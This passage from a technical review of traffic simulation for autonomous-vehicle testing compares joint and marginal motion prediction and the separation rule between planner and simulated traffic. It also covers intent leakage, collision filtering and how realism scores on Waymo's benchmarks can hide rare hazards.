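Most joint and marginal models also differ in many other ways. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* controls for this by building every method on the same network, SIMPL, and comparing them on the test set of Argoverse 2, another public dataset. Each method predicts six futures, each six seconds long. The error and collision rate below are for the predicted future closest to the recording.

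| Method | Average error (m) | Road users in a collision | Time per scene (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal predictions, recombined | 0.98 | 0.94% | 32 |
| Joint objective, same network | 1.03 | 0.93% | 16 |
| Joint objective, separate decoder for each future | 0.95 | 0.91% | 17 |
| The same, with a transformer linking the futures | 0.90 | 0.85% | 20 |
| Random variables, more varied draws | 0.84 | 1.53% | 23 |
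| Random variables, less varied draws | 0.88 | 1.14% | 23 |

Recombining the marginal predictions worked surprisingly well. For each scene, the method multiplies the road users' probabilities and keeps the six combinations with the highest products. This still assumes independence, and at the merge it would rank all four combinations equally. Yet its collision rate was almost the same as that of the network trained with the joint objective, and it was slightly more accurate; joint training was worthwhile only with a better decoder.

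The models with random variables had the smallest errors and the most collisions, so being close to the recording does not guarantee consistency. The team thinks separate draws for each road user sometimes combine unrealistically.

For a simulator, the other five futures matter as much as the closest one. In an example scene, the most consistent model in the table predicted one future in which both cars suddenly drove backwards and another in which they stopped abruptly. Its training objective corrects only the best future, so it doesn't discourage absurd ones. The model with more varied random draws produced six plausible futures for the same scene, and in each, one car yielded to the other. One scene is weak evidence, but a simulator that picks futures at random might do better with that model despite its higher collision rate in the table.

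### The case for marginal models

Marginal models are simpler and often more accurate for each road user. Scene Transformer's average error for vehicles over eight seconds was 1.17 metres in the marginal version and 1.53 in the joint one. When *JFP* tested both versions on up to 40 road users per scene, the joint version had fewer overlaps per scene (0.83, against 1.60) but a larger error per road user (0.61 metres, against 0.35). MultiPath++, a better marginal model, had 0.99 overlaps per scene and an error of 0.30 metres.

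A marginal model that makes better use of the recorded past can remove many conflicts without any joint sampling, because the conflicts come from uncertainty about what each road user will do. If exactly one of two cars goes, and A is that car with probability *p*, independent draws make both go with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is 25% when the two cars are equally likely to go, but under 5% when the recorded past makes A 95% likely to be the one that goes.

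Some of the joint models' lower accuracy comes from the format of the benchmarks. Suppose two cars at opposite ends of a scene each have three plausible routes. A marginal model can cover them with three predictions per car, while a joint model needs nine complete futures, but the benchmark allows only six. Ngiam and colleagues found that their joint model fell further behind as the number of road users grew, which fits this explanation. A simulator can draw any number of rollouts, so the limit matters much less there.

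Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate*, found an even larger accuracy advantage for marginal predictions. They compared a joint model with a combination of each road user's best marginal prediction. The combination had a lower average error than the joint model (0.48 metres against 0.68) but a higher collision rate (0.02 against 0.01). A simulator could not use this method, because choosing the best predictions requires knowing the recorded future. The collision rates are rounded so much that the true ratio between them could be anywhere from about one to five.

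Hybrid methods are meant to keep both advantages. *JAM* (2025) first proposes futures for each road user separately (marginal prediction), then predicts jointly for two interacting road users, with up to 32 neighbours as context. This covers the merge between A and B, but not a queue of cars that all respond to it.

In simulation, marginal models are easiest to justify when steps are short. A developer who can use short steps may need only independent draws within each one.

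### Counting who goes first

A developer could test the effects of sampling method and re-planning interval directly, using recorded merges and junctions where two road users, A and B, arrive at about the same time. These recordings would be kept out of the training data. The same network would then simulate each meeting with different re-planning intervals, drawing the two users' moves either independently or one after the other. For each version, the developer would count how often A goes first, B goes first, both go and both wait, and compare the shares with those in the recordings. Counting the cases where both wait matters because an overlap rate misses them.

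A thousand meetings would be enough to detect large differences. If the illustrative rates were right, both cars would start in about 26 of them (give or take five) with a 0.1-second interval, and in about 128 with a half-second interval. If sampling road users' actions one after another brought the counts no closer to the recordings, independent draws within a short step would be better because they are simpler and faster.

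A developer could not use this test to determine how often drivers fail together, because failures to brake are rare in the recordings and two at once are rarer still. To estimate the correlation, the developer would need crash reports that give the weather and describe what every driver did, including those who stopped.

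## What the traffic model may know about the tested vehicle

Sampling road users' futures together keeps them consistent, but the tested vehicle's future has to be left out because a separate planner, often newer than the traffic model, controls that vehicle. The simulated drivers therefore have to respond to the tested vehicle without access to its future movements. Otherwise, they can make room for manoeuvres that haven't begun, and a reckless planner may do well in the test.

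### The separation rule

WOSAC's rule for keeping the planner and the traffic apart is a formula for the probability of a rollout:

$$p(\text{rollout}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(u_t \mid h_t)$$

Here *a*ₜ is the tested vehicle's move at step *t*, *u*ₜ is everyone else's moves, and *h*ₜ is the shared past: the map, the traffic lights and all positions before step *t*. The planner π and the traffic model *p* both depend on *h*ₜ, but the traffic's move does not depend on *a*ₜ or on anything the planner intends. A developer can therefore replace π with another planner without changing *p*. Waymo gives this as the reason for the rule, saying that the traffic model should work, at least in principle, with new "releases" of the driving software. This independence is also why the planner's probabilities cancel in importance weights.

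Montali and colleagues illustrate the rules with a valid and an invalid program. The valid one repeats three steps 80 times:

1. The planner receives the shared past and chooses the tested vehicle's next position.
2. Each simulated agent's model receives the same shared past and chooses that agent's next position.
3. The simulator adds all the new positions to the shared past.

In the invalid program, the tested vehicle's model receives only the recorded second of history and outputs all 80 positions at once. Each agent's model does the same, and the simulator combines the results. The planner and the traffic are still separate, but the tested vehicle and the agents don't react to one another. In the late merge, the valid program lets B's model respond a tenth of a second after the tested vehicle crosses the line, while the invalid program fixes B's positions for the next eight seconds before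 the merge starts.

A valid entry thus has to be both separated and closed loop, and several well-known models meet only one of these requirements or neither:

| Model | Planner and traffic separate | Agents observe the scene again |
|---|---|---|
| MVTE | Yes | Every 0.1 s |
| Collision Avoidance Detour (CAD) | Yes | Never |
| SceneDiffuser with amortised diffusion | No | Every 0.1 s |
| MTR+++ | No | Every 2 s |
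| Joint-MultiPath++ | No | Never |

Waymo's 2024 rules loosened the closed-loop requirement by accepting models that make a new prediction only once a second and fill in the positions in between. Such a model can comply even if a simulated agent responds almost a second late.

The rule separates one vehicle from all the others. It doesn't require the others to be independent of each other. A developer may split the traffic further, into one model per agent:

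$$p(u_t \mid h_t) = \prod_i p(u_t^i \mid h_t)$$

But a single network may also sample the next moves of B, the lorry and every pedestrian together, which preserves the benefits of joint sampling for all the simulated agents.

### Observing a merge and causing one

Some models generate the whole scene at once, including the tested vehicle. To test a new planner with such a model, a developer might fix the tested vehicle's future to the planner's trajectory and let the model generate the other road users' motion. This gives the wrong answer even if the model has learned the recorded traffic perfectly.

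Suppose that in the recordings, B yields half the time when another car approaches on the slip road. The human driving that car watches B and merges in 90% of cases if B yields, and in 10% if B doesn't.

| | Human merges | Human waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B yields** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **B does not yield** | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Among the recordings with a merge, B yielded in 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%. Suppose a developer tests a planner that always merges, whatever B does. Given the merge, the model generates a B that yields 90% of the time, so the planner meets a conflict in 10% of rollouts. On the road, in half of the cases B would not have yielded, so the true conflict rate, before anyone reacts to the merge, is 50%.

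The model has answered a different question from the one the developer asked. It gives the probability that B was yielding, given that somebody was seen to merge. A human merge is evidence about B, because humans mostly merge when there is room. A merge by this planner is no evidence at all. Statisticians distinguish between observing an event and intervening to cause it, and write the second with a "do":

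$$P(\text{B yields} \mid \text{merge}) = 0.9 \qquad\qquad P(\text{B yields} \mid \text{do(merge)}) = 0.5$$

In the second expression, B's probability of yielding is the same as before the merge. Even if B was not yielding, it may still brake once the tested vehicle appears in front of it. If 2% of non-yielding drivers fail to brake, the planner crashes in 0.5 × 0.02 = 1% of merges on the road. The whole-scene model gives 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%, which makes the planner look five times safer than it is.

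The error can also go the other way. The whole-scene model gives every planner the conflict rate of the recorded humans, so a planner more careful than they were looks worse than it should:

| Planner | Merges if B yields | Merges if B does not | True share of merges with a conflict | Share in the whole-scene model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always merges | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Drives like the recorded humans | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
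| More careful | 90% | 1% | 1.1% | 10% |

A developer could not tell the three planners apart by this measure. The model is accurate only for the planner that drives like the humans in the recordings, and simulation is least necessary for testing that planner.

A factorised rollout avoids the problem. The traffic model first samples whether B starts to yield, using only the shared past, and B does so half the time. The planner then observes B and merges or waits. Replacing the planner changes how often the tested vehicle merges into a closing gap, but the gap still closes half the time.

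### Causal conditioning in MotionLM

A planner needs to predict how other road users will respond to its vehicle's actions. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) poses this question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Its model receives one road user's entire future trajectory and predicts B's in a single pass, so B's predicted motion in the first second can depend on what the other road user does in the eighth.

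Seff and colleagues call this acausal conditioning and compare it with a causal version. In both, road user A follows its recorded trajectory and MotionLM predicts the motion of road user B. In the causal version, the model predicts each of B's half-second moves using A's trajectory only up to that point. In the acausal version, it gets A's full eight-second trajectory at the start.

| What the model knows about A's future | Accuracy (soft mAP, higher is better) | Average error (m) |
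|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.395 | 0.607 |
| Only what A has done so far | 0.410 | 0.600 |
| The whole trajectory | 0.427 | 0.590 |

Acausal conditioning improved the accuracy score by 8.2%, compared with 3.7% for causal conditioning. Seff and colleagues still think it is the wrong choice for predicting reactions. The extra accuracy comes largely from predictions that make no sense if B is reacting to A.

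They give the example of a self-driving car that has stopped behind another car. In recordings, the car behind nearly always moves off after the car in front does. If the planner uses an acausal model to evaluate driving forward now, the model predicts that the car in front will move too, because the two events occur together in the recordings. The plan looks safe, but in reality the car in front stays where it is and the self-driving car runs into it.

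The causal version approximates an intervention. In a causal diagram, arrows normally run from B's earlier moves to each of A's moves. Forcing A to follow a given trajectory deletes those arrows but keeps the ones from A's past moves to B's later ones. In an example from Seff and colleagues, the model's most likely prediction is that a pedestrian crosses the road. When they fix a nearby vehicle's turn, the model predicts that the pedestrian will wait instead.

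Respecting the order of events does not guarantee the right answer, as Seff and colleagues acknowledge, because recordings are incomplete. In the merge example, suppose B's driver flashes the headlights to let the other car in, but doesn't change speed until that car has started to merge. The human merges in 90% of cases after a flash and 10% without one. The recording doesn't include headlights, so a step-by-step model learns that B makes room 90% of the time once a car starts to merge. A planner that ignores headlights and always merges will then find room in 90% of rollouts, but in only 50% of cases on the road. The simulator makes the same error as before, even though it follows the separation rule.

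Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that a model can accept an action as input without correctly predicting its effects. Recordings contain only the consequences of actions that drivers took. The paper recommends stating the causal assumptions and supporting them, where possible, with controlled or natural experiments. For the merge, that could mean staging merges on a test track at randomly chosen moments, so that their timing carries no information about B.

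### When private plans reach other drivers

Traffic models can also break the separation without anyone imposing a trajectory, if information about one agent's plans reaches the others. Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026) call this intent leakage in *CaFe*, which studies simulators that a test engineer steers with written instructions. The engineer might tell vehicle A to cut in late ahead of B and give B no instruction, expecting B to brake when the cut-in becomes visible. If the instruction leaks to B, B slows down beforehand and the difficult situation never occurs.

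Suppose that in the late merge B reacts early, braking gently at 2 m/s² for the two seconds before the tested vehicle crosses the line. B loses four metres, so the gap is 14 metres instead of 10, and B is travelling at about 66 km/h instead of 80. When the tested vehicle slows to 70 km/h for the lorry, B is already slower and never catches up. The simulator therefore reports a comfortable merge, even though the planner made the same bad decision.

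An early reaction is hard to spot in a single rollout, since real drivers also brake early when they anticipate something. Comparing rollouts with and without the instruction doesn't help by itself, because A moves differently without it and B should respond to that. Tung and colleagues get round this with a paired replay test:

1. Run the scene with the instructions, and save the random numbers and the motion of every instructed agent.
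2. Run it again from the same start with the same random numbers, but without the instructions. The instructed agents now replay their saved motion.
3. Compare the agents that never had an instruction.

In a simulator without leakage, these agents move identically in both runs. The proof goes step by step. Let *c* be the shared past, ξ the random numbers, *C*ᵢ agent *i*'s own instruction and *C* the instructions of everyone. An agent's next position *x*ᵢ is free of leakage if

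$$p(x_i \mid c, \xi, C) = p(x_i \mid c, \xi, C_i)$$

B has no instruction in either run, so its next position depends only on *c* and ξ. These are the same at the start, so B makes the same first move in both runs. The instructed agents replay their first moves, so the shared past is also the same at the second step, and so on to the end. Any difference between the runs must therefore come from the instructions affecting B through something other than visible motion.

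CaFe is a diffusion model built to pass this test. Every simulated second, the same network runs twice. The public run has no instructions and predicts everyone's motion from what has happened so far. In the private run, each agent gets its own instruction. When the network plans B's motion, it uses B's private information and the public predictions for everyone else. B can anticipate, as a human would, that a car drifting towards the line will merge. But A's instruction affects only A's private plan, which the network never uses for anyone else, so the instruction can influence B only through how A actually drives.

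The team built several versions of the model on the same network and ran each on 1,000 scenes. The table shows the share of nearby moving agents without instructions that ended up more than half a metre from their position in the paired run.

| What an agent can use about the others | Displaced after 1 s | Displaced after 8 s | Realism score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their instructions | 22.2% | 82.7% | 0.7651 | 6.06% |
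| Their planned motion | 0.1% | 26.7% | 0.7628 | 5.82% |
| Only their past motion | 0% | 0% | 0.7475 | 10.42% |
| Public predictions of their motion (CaFe) | 0% | 0% | 0.7631 | 4.81% |

Giving each agent a private instruction was not enough to prevent leakage, because the agents could still use each other's planned motion. The realism score did not reflect this leakage, and the version with the most leakage scored highest of the four. ECoSim, a separate published model, scored even higher (0.7685) and displaced 22.6% of agents.

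The zeros follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the team implemented it correctly. The last two rows are more informative. Agents that used only past motion could not leak anything, but they collided more than twice as often as CaFe's. A traffic model evidently needs to anticipate other road users, and it can do this without access to their plans.

It is less clear how much harm the leakage does. After eight seconds, displaced agents were on average about three to four metres from their positions in the paired run, easily enough to change a merge. But displacement includes knock-on effects and changes unrelated to anticipation. In a separate test of timing, Tung and colleagues found that B's motion changed before A's in 2.6% of rollouts when agents could use each other's planned motion, and in none with CaFe. In another test, with A's motion fixed, B hit A in 5.3% of rollouts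 with access to planned motion and in 5.8% with CaFe, a difference that could be due to chance. The study shows that leakage is widespread and that a developer can remove it without losing realism, but it does not show that leakage prevents many collisions.

The instructions also had little effect on the agents that received them. CaFe's agents carried out 40.8% of the instructed actions at about the right time, but a model given no instructions matched 38.0% of them by driving normally. A stronger signal might have changed the other agents' behaviour more.

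A planner's intended trajectory would be such a signal, because it specifies exactly where the tested vehicle is intended to go. Tung and colleagues tested only written instructions and say that goal points and sketched routes remain untested, so applying their results to planners is an inference. Their test should be easy to adapt. A developer would run the planner, save the tested vehicle's motion, and replay it with no planner attached. If the surrounding traffic changes, the traffic model was using something other than the tested vehicle's visible driving.

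Giving the tested vehicle's planned moves to a traffic model that re-plans slowly may prevent some conflicts, but it also gives simulated vehicle B information about a merge before any human driver could have it.

### Throwing away the rollouts that crash

A common way to make simulated traffic look better is to draw a future, check it for collisions and draw again if there are any. The traffic model itself stays the same, so this may seem harmless. But the surviving rollouts have a different distribution, in which the probability of each traffic move becomes

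$$\tilde p(u_t \mid h_t) = p(u_t \mid h_t)\;\frac{P(\text{no crash} \mid h_t, u_t)}{P(\text{no crash} \mid h_t)}$$

Moves that lead to a later crash become less likely. Whether a move leads to a crash depends on what the planner will do, so the traffic's behavior is now influenced by the planner's future actions. That breaks the separation rule, even if two separate programs produced the original draws.

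Suppose for simplicity that every merge in front of a B that isn't yielding ends in a crash. The planner that always merges then crashes in half of all draws. If the simulator allows up to ten draws to avoid a crash, a crash remains only when all ten draws crash, which happens in 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of rollouts. B nearly always yields because the simulator has discarded the futures in which it didn't. The more careful planner, which crashes in about 1% of its merges, would have practically no crashes left. Both planners look excellent to the developer, although without redrawing the first crashes about 45 times as often per merge.

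*The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Qian, Xiu and Tian, 2023) describes a filter of this type in MTR+++. Every two seconds, a prediction model proposes six trajectories for each road user, including the tested vehicle. The program marks every pair of trajectories that would collide, then searches for a set with one trajectory per road user and as few collisions as possible. The tested vehicle's motion therefore depends on what the other road users are about to do, and vice versa. A new planner wouldn't fit into this scheme, because it doesn't offer six trajectories for the simulator to choose from.

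The filter barely helped in the benchmark. On 287 validation scenes, Qian and colleagues measured a realism score of 0.4753 with the filter and 0.4743 when every road user took its most likely trajectory.

*Collision Avoidance Detour for Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting* (CAD; Chiu and Smith, 2023) uses two versions of a prediction model. Each version predicts the tested vehicle and the main surrounding road users, and redraws futures that contain collisions, up to ten draws in all. One version keeps only the tested vehicle's trajectory, and the other keeps only the trajectories of the other road users. Chiu and Smith argue that CAD satisfies the separation rule because the two versions exchange no information.

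Montali and colleagues accept this argument and fault CAD only for being open loop. They cite CAD for their warning that collision filters can make the planner look better than it is, but the warning fits MTR+++ better. CAD's traffic avoids the tested vehicle's predicted trajectory, and no step checks the final traffic against the vehicle's final trajectory. If a developer put in a planner that drove differently from the prediction, any collisions between it and the traffic would stay in the results.

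CAD's filter is also very weak, because it counts a collision only if the centres of two road users come within ten centimetres. Two cars side by side touch when their centres are about two metres apart. This may partly explain why CAD's likelihood score for collisions was only 0.568, compared with 0.861 for MTR+++.

A developer can reduce false collisions without breaking the rule by letting simulated drivers avoid the crashes they could foresee. CaFe checks each agent's plan against the public predictions for the other agents and adjusts the plan if it overlaps with them. The adjustments, which also keep agents on the road, raised CaFe's realism score from 0.7481 to 0.7631 and lowered its collision rate from 7.1% to 4.81%. Because the public predictions, like a human driver's expectations, are sometimes wrong, some collisions remain.

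Recordings can have a similar effect to a filter, since human drivers resolve nearly all conflicts before they become crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two models, Vista and GEM, that generate camera video of what will happen if a car follows a given trajectory. Given footage from up to two seconds before real crashes and the trajectory the car took, the models often generated a future without a collision. A simulator can therefore hide the planner's intentions from the traffic model and still produce traffic that gets out of the tested vehicle's way.

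### The case for sampling the whole scene

A strong argument for whole-scene models is that they tend to get better realism scores. SceneDiffuser's larger network, for example, scored 0.736 without re-planning and 0.703 with amortised diffusion. Someone who cares most about resemblance to real traffic might prefer the version without re-planning. Sampling all the futures together can also reproduce the effects of eye contact and other cues that the recordings leave out.

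Jiang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They point out that the version without re-planning would not be a valid WOSAC entry, because it cannot react to an outside planner. Its advantage is also uneven. It scored higher on matching recorded speeds (0.399 against 0.310) and staying on the road (0.893 against 0.833), but lower on acceleration (0.225 against 0.389), and slightly more of its agents collided (7.0% against 6.4%).

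For simplicity, Jiang and colleagues let the same network move the tested vehicle and the traffic together in both versions. The drop in the score therefore results from frequent re-planning with this model and doesn't measure the effect of separating the two. CaFe provides closer evidence on the effect of withholding information. Its scores were practically equal, at 0.7628 with access to others' plans and 0.7631 without it.

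The realism score is also poor evidence in this dispute. In WOSAC, the entrant's own model drives the tested vehicle, and the score compares its driving with that of the human in the recording. This is the middle row in the table of three planners, where the whole-scene model gives the right answer. WOSAC never substitutes a planner that drives differently, which is the only case where the whole-scene model's errors appear.

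### A test with an unfamiliar planner

As a remedy, Montali and colleagues suggest that entrants submit their traffic models as software instead of uploading finished trajectories. The organisers would connect these models to planners that the entrants have never had access to, and could then measure how the traffic behaves around a vehicle the entrant doesn't control. Under the 2025 rules, entrants still simulate the tested vehicle themselves.

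Running the software would not automatically reveal every violation, because a traffic model that can store information between steps might plan all eight seconds at the start and then release the plan one step at a time. Montali and colleagues conclude that the organisers would have to require models that store nothing between steps and receive the whole shared past again at each step.

The organisers also cannot apply the realism score in the usual way, because no recording shows how people would have responded to the new planner in the same scene. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) raises a related doubt about WOSAC's score. The score was designed for judging traffic simulators, and the paper examines whether it is also suitable for judging a model used to train another driving policy.

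But the organisers could test for advance knowledge without any recording. They would write two planners that drive identically down the slip road until the tested vehicle reaches the gap, where one merges and the other stays in its lane. Nothing B can observe before then differs between the planners, so B should yield equally often in both sets of rollouts. In the whole-scene model from the example, B would yield in 90% of rollouts with the merging planner and in 10% with the other. Twenty rollouts with each planner would be enough to expose a difference that large. A smaller leak that raised B's yielding from 50% to 60% would take about 390 rollouts with each planner to detect with 80% probability.

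The result would depend only on how the traffic behaves, not on how the model is designed. If a whole-scene model passed, developers would have little reason to reject it for breaking a formal rule, and its higher realism score would count in its favour. If it failed, that score would mislead anyone testing a new planner. The test covers only what B does before the two planners diverge. To find out whether B then brakes as a person would, developers still need observations of people responding to unfamiliar driving.

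## Does fidelity to recorded traffic hide rare hazards?

A traffic model can satisfy the separation rule and still contain too few dangerous drivers. A perfect copy of human traffic would not have this problem, because every hazard would occur at its true rate.

Developers fit traffic models to recordings that contain almost no crashes, then score them on one recorded future per scene. A model can therefore stop producing rare hazards without its realism score falling. But most collisions in today's simulated traffic are modeling errors, so a drop in collisions can also mean that the traffic has become more realistic. Developers need a way to tell whether a model has lost real hazards or is making fewer errors.

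### What a deleted hazard does to the score

Suppose that one in every 10,000 scenes contains a certain kind of crash, and that nothing in the first second of history gives it away. Only four or five of WOSAC's 44,920 test scenes would then contain it. The collision likelihood is roughly the share of rollouts that agree with the recording, so with *p* = 0.0001 the averages are

$$\text{perfect model: } (1-p)^2 + p^2 \approx 0.9998 \qquad\quad \text{crash deleted: } 1-p = 0.9999$$

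The model without the crash scores slightly higher because the perfect model's rare crashes nearly always fall in scenes where the recording has none. This lowers the perfect model's score by more than it gains in the four or five scenes where the recording has a crash. Collisions have a weight of 0.25 in the 2025 metrics, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, so the overall scores differ by 0.000025. That is about a twelfth of the standard error Ahmadi and colleagues reported for their scores.

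Averaging logarithms instead would rank the two models correctly, because a model's score drops sharply when it gives a recorded event almost no probability. But the difference would still be small. A model that made the crash 100 times too rare would have a geometric mean likelihood of 0.9986, compared with 0.9990 for the perfect model.

*Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) reports a similar problem with counts of vehicles entering a scene. A likelihood score wrongly gave the best results to scenes that no vehicle entered. The team switched to a measure that compares whole distributions. For collisions and road departures, the team averages a likelihood measure with a distribution measure.

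Montali and colleagues partly concede the point about their own benchmark. They write that minimising collisions "could be seen as trimming the tail of the distribution", and that WOMD has few examples from that tail. But they gave collisions and road departures double weight, which mostly rewards models whose agents never crash, because nearly all recorded drives contain no crashes.

They propose to "fatten the tails" of the test data, either by generating difficult starting situations or by searching real driving for more close calls and collisions. The second option seems more useful here, because a generated situation has no recorded outcome and so cannot show how often people would have failed to cope with it.

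### Recorded collisions that never happened

Cornelisse checked 5,000 randomly chosen WOMD training scenes and found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and a road departure in 16.3%. She thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the dataset represents ordinary driving. A slightly misplaced box is enough to make two cars overlap in the data.

The collision rate in the recordings depends on which road users one counts. Wang and colleagues included every moving road user and found collisions for 0.56% of them, and in 5.2% of scenes. Even 0.56% is about 40,000 times the rate at which an average American driver crashes, so a model that learns about collisions from these recordings is learning almost entirely from labelling errors.

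These errors matter for the realism score because collisions and road departures together carry half of its weight. Cornelisse removed all scenes with either kind of event. On the remaining scenes, 32 copies of the recording scored 0.820 and a random policy scored 0.454. Adding one collision to every copy lowered the score to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of a single copy hardly changed the score, because it depends only on whether a road user collides in a rollout, not on how often or how badly.

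She then went back to ordinary scenes and scored a copy of the recorded driving with every collision and road departure removed. Although the copy otherwise matched human driving, it scored only 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites this result as a reason to rely mainly on a different measure, the share of generated scenes that are valid.

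The gap between 0.820 and 0.72 probably overstates the effect, since the two figures come from different sets of scenes. If the score were a simple average over trajectories, removing the events would lower it by about 0.25 × (0.042 + 0.163) = 0.05, or half the gap. The rest may come from the choice of scenes or from how the score combines results across road users.

The experiment also provides little evidence about real hazards, because the flawless driver lost points for not reproducing labelling errors. The score rewards the absence of a crash when a scene is labelled correctly, and a crash that never happened when it is mislabelled. Distracted drivers hardly affect the score in either case.

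Cornelisse recommends separating safety from human-likeness and treating collisions and road departures in ordinary driving as violations of a hard constraint. She is mainly concerned with evaluating driving policies, and the constraint makes sense for a planner. But if a developer applied it to the simulated traffic used to estimate a crash rate, it would also remove the two drivers in 100 who fail to brake in the late merge because they are looking at their phones.

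### Hard braking and unseen causes

Close calls are more common than crashes, but the recordings may understate them too. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared WOMD with helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler, and found that WOMD under-represented short gaps and abrupt braking. One likely reason is that Waymo's labelling software estimates each position from both earlier and later frames, which smooths the tracks and can erase a sudden stop.

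Zhang and colleagues caution that the taxis ran newer software than the vehicles in WOMD, and that the cities and measurement methods differed. The comparison is also about the driving of self-driving cars, so it is only indirect evidence about how the people around them behave. But the smoothing applies to every road user in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding that 71.7% of traffic-light states in the raw data are missing or unknown, which must make it hard for a model to learn how often drivers run red lights.

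Wang and colleagues also point out that a car may brake for an obstacle that the recording vehicle's sensors cannot detect, for example because a lorry blocks the view. The recording then contains the stop but not its cause, and a model trained on it may learn to stop for no reason. In simulation, such a stop can cause a collision that looks like a rare hazard but results from the model's error.

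### Removing errors or removing hazards

Simulated traffic with no hazards can make a planner look perfect. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) describes five million short tests of one planner in each of two kinds of traffic. The planner never crashed in SUMO's traffic, which is designed to be accident-free, but it crashed 276 times in traffic fitted to real driving data. The second result isn't necessarily accurate either. The tests covered about 1.2 million miles, so the planner crashed more than 100 times as often as an average American driver. The planner and the simulated traffic may both have contributed to this high rate.

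Wang and colleagues tried to remove errors from CAT-K's traffic with a method called CRAFT. They had CAT-K simulate several futures per scene, used rules to label unreasonable behaviour, and trained a second network to recognise it. During simulation, this network lowers the probability of moves that lead to such behaviour. The share of moving road users that collided fell from 3.41% to 2.46%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7189.

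The team argues that the score favours similarity to incomplete recordings. Their own figures suggest a further explanation, that CRAFT removed much of the ordinary variety along with some of the collisions. Before the change, a rollout was on average 3.9 metres from the recording, and the closest of 32 was 2.0 metres away. Afterwards, the average was 3.5 metres and the closest was 3.3 metres, because the 32 rollouts had become nearly identical.

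The same question applies to a larger system, the simulator that *Apollo World* (2026) describes. It comes from Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go robotaxi service. Its simulated agents are token models trained first by imitation, then in closed loop on their own rollouts, and finally by reinforcement learning. The last stage subtracts 10 points for a collision and two for coming too close to another road user, with smaller penalties for straying from the recorded path. The table gives the results over four seconds.

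| | Imitation | Closed-loop training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from recording | 0.79 m | 0.74 m | 0.78 m |
| Collisions | 1.60% | 1.51% | 0.60% |
| Collisions with the tested vehicle | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| Agents that reached their goal | 77.3% | 81.4% | 83.4% |

Nearly all the collisions that reinforcement learning removed must have been errors. At the average American crash rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h crashes about once in 15 million four-second periods. Even if the remaining 0.60% collision rate counts any collision among 50 vehicles, it is about 1,800 times too high, because real traffic would produce about one collision per 300,000 scenes.

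This doesn't show that the real hazards survived. Reinforcement learning penalises a collision equally whether it comes from a modelling error or a plausibly distracted driver. Errors outnumber distracted drivers so heavily that training could have eliminated every distracted driver and the collision rate would look the same. The penalty for closeness also discourages close calls, which happen in real traffic. The extra four centimetres of displacement can't show whether the hazards survived either, because that average mostly reflects ordinary driving.

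Other parts of the simulator are more certain to remove hazards. By default, each agent takes its most probable movement. If B has a 98% chance of braking after the late merge and a 2% chance of holding its speed, B brakes in every run. A separate program also checks each movement for collisions and, if it finds one, tries to substitute a safer plan. Baidu's team switched this program off to measure the agents' own behaviour.

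The team also ran Apollo Go's driving software among these agents. In scenes chosen for recorded conflicts, replayed traffic always led to a collision, while reacting agents avoided it in 93.68% of cases, a figure the team calls the repair rate. Many of those collisions were probably artefacts of replay. But if the software had cut in so closely that some human drivers would have hit it, an agent that always brakes in time would "repair" that collision too.

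Testers can make simulated agents more aggressive by changing how the agents choose movements. In dense traffic, this raised the rate of collisions with the tested vehicle from 3.8% to 15.6%, while the most cautious setting lowered it to 2.1%. More aggressive agents give testers more hazards, but testers still can't tell from this which setting matches real traffic.

### Variety is not hazard coverage

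A model can produce many different futures and still miss a hazard. In the late merge, B might brake early, brake late, change lanes or speed up slightly to discourage the other driver. These are all ordinary responses, and a thousand futures like them could all omit the case in which B's driver is not looking.

In *ECoSim*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured variety and collisions in the same experiment. They added small control networks to existing traffic models so that a tester can direct an agent with a sketched path, a code for a driving pattern or a written instruction. They then gave 250 agents manoeuvres borrowed from drivers in similar situations, and measured variety by counting the map grid squares that the simulated paths covered.

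| Control | Squares covered | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 201 | 5.6% |
| Sketched path | 287 | 8.4% |
| Code for a driving pattern | 254 | 7.7% |
| Written instruction | 283 | 5.2% |

Written instructions increased variety by about 40%, yet collisions fell slightly. Sketches increased variety by about as much but raised collisions by half. More variety therefore does not reliably bring more danger, and the extra collisions may be errors caused by forcing an agent into an unsuitable manoeuvre. The grid is also poor at detecting hazards like the one in the late merge, because a driver who fails to brake stays in the same lane as one who brakes, so the count hardly changes.

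In another experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for rare behaviour directly by taking the 0.1% of scenes that were hardest for a traffic model to predict. They picked out behaviour such as tight merges and aggressive U-turns and transferred it to new scenes. Agents collided in 15.7% of cases when the new scene resembled the old one, and in 31.8% when the team chose the scene at random. Because this method selects for behaviour that is hard to predict, it can include harmless cases, such as someone wandering across an empty square, and miss dangerous ones that are easy to predict, such as a driver carrying on at 80 km/h until they crash.

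Lu and colleagues tried to control safety itself. Their model, CNeVA, rates each recorded driver on safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. During training, the generator receives these ratings in standardised form, with noise added:

$$\lambda = \tilde{G} + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

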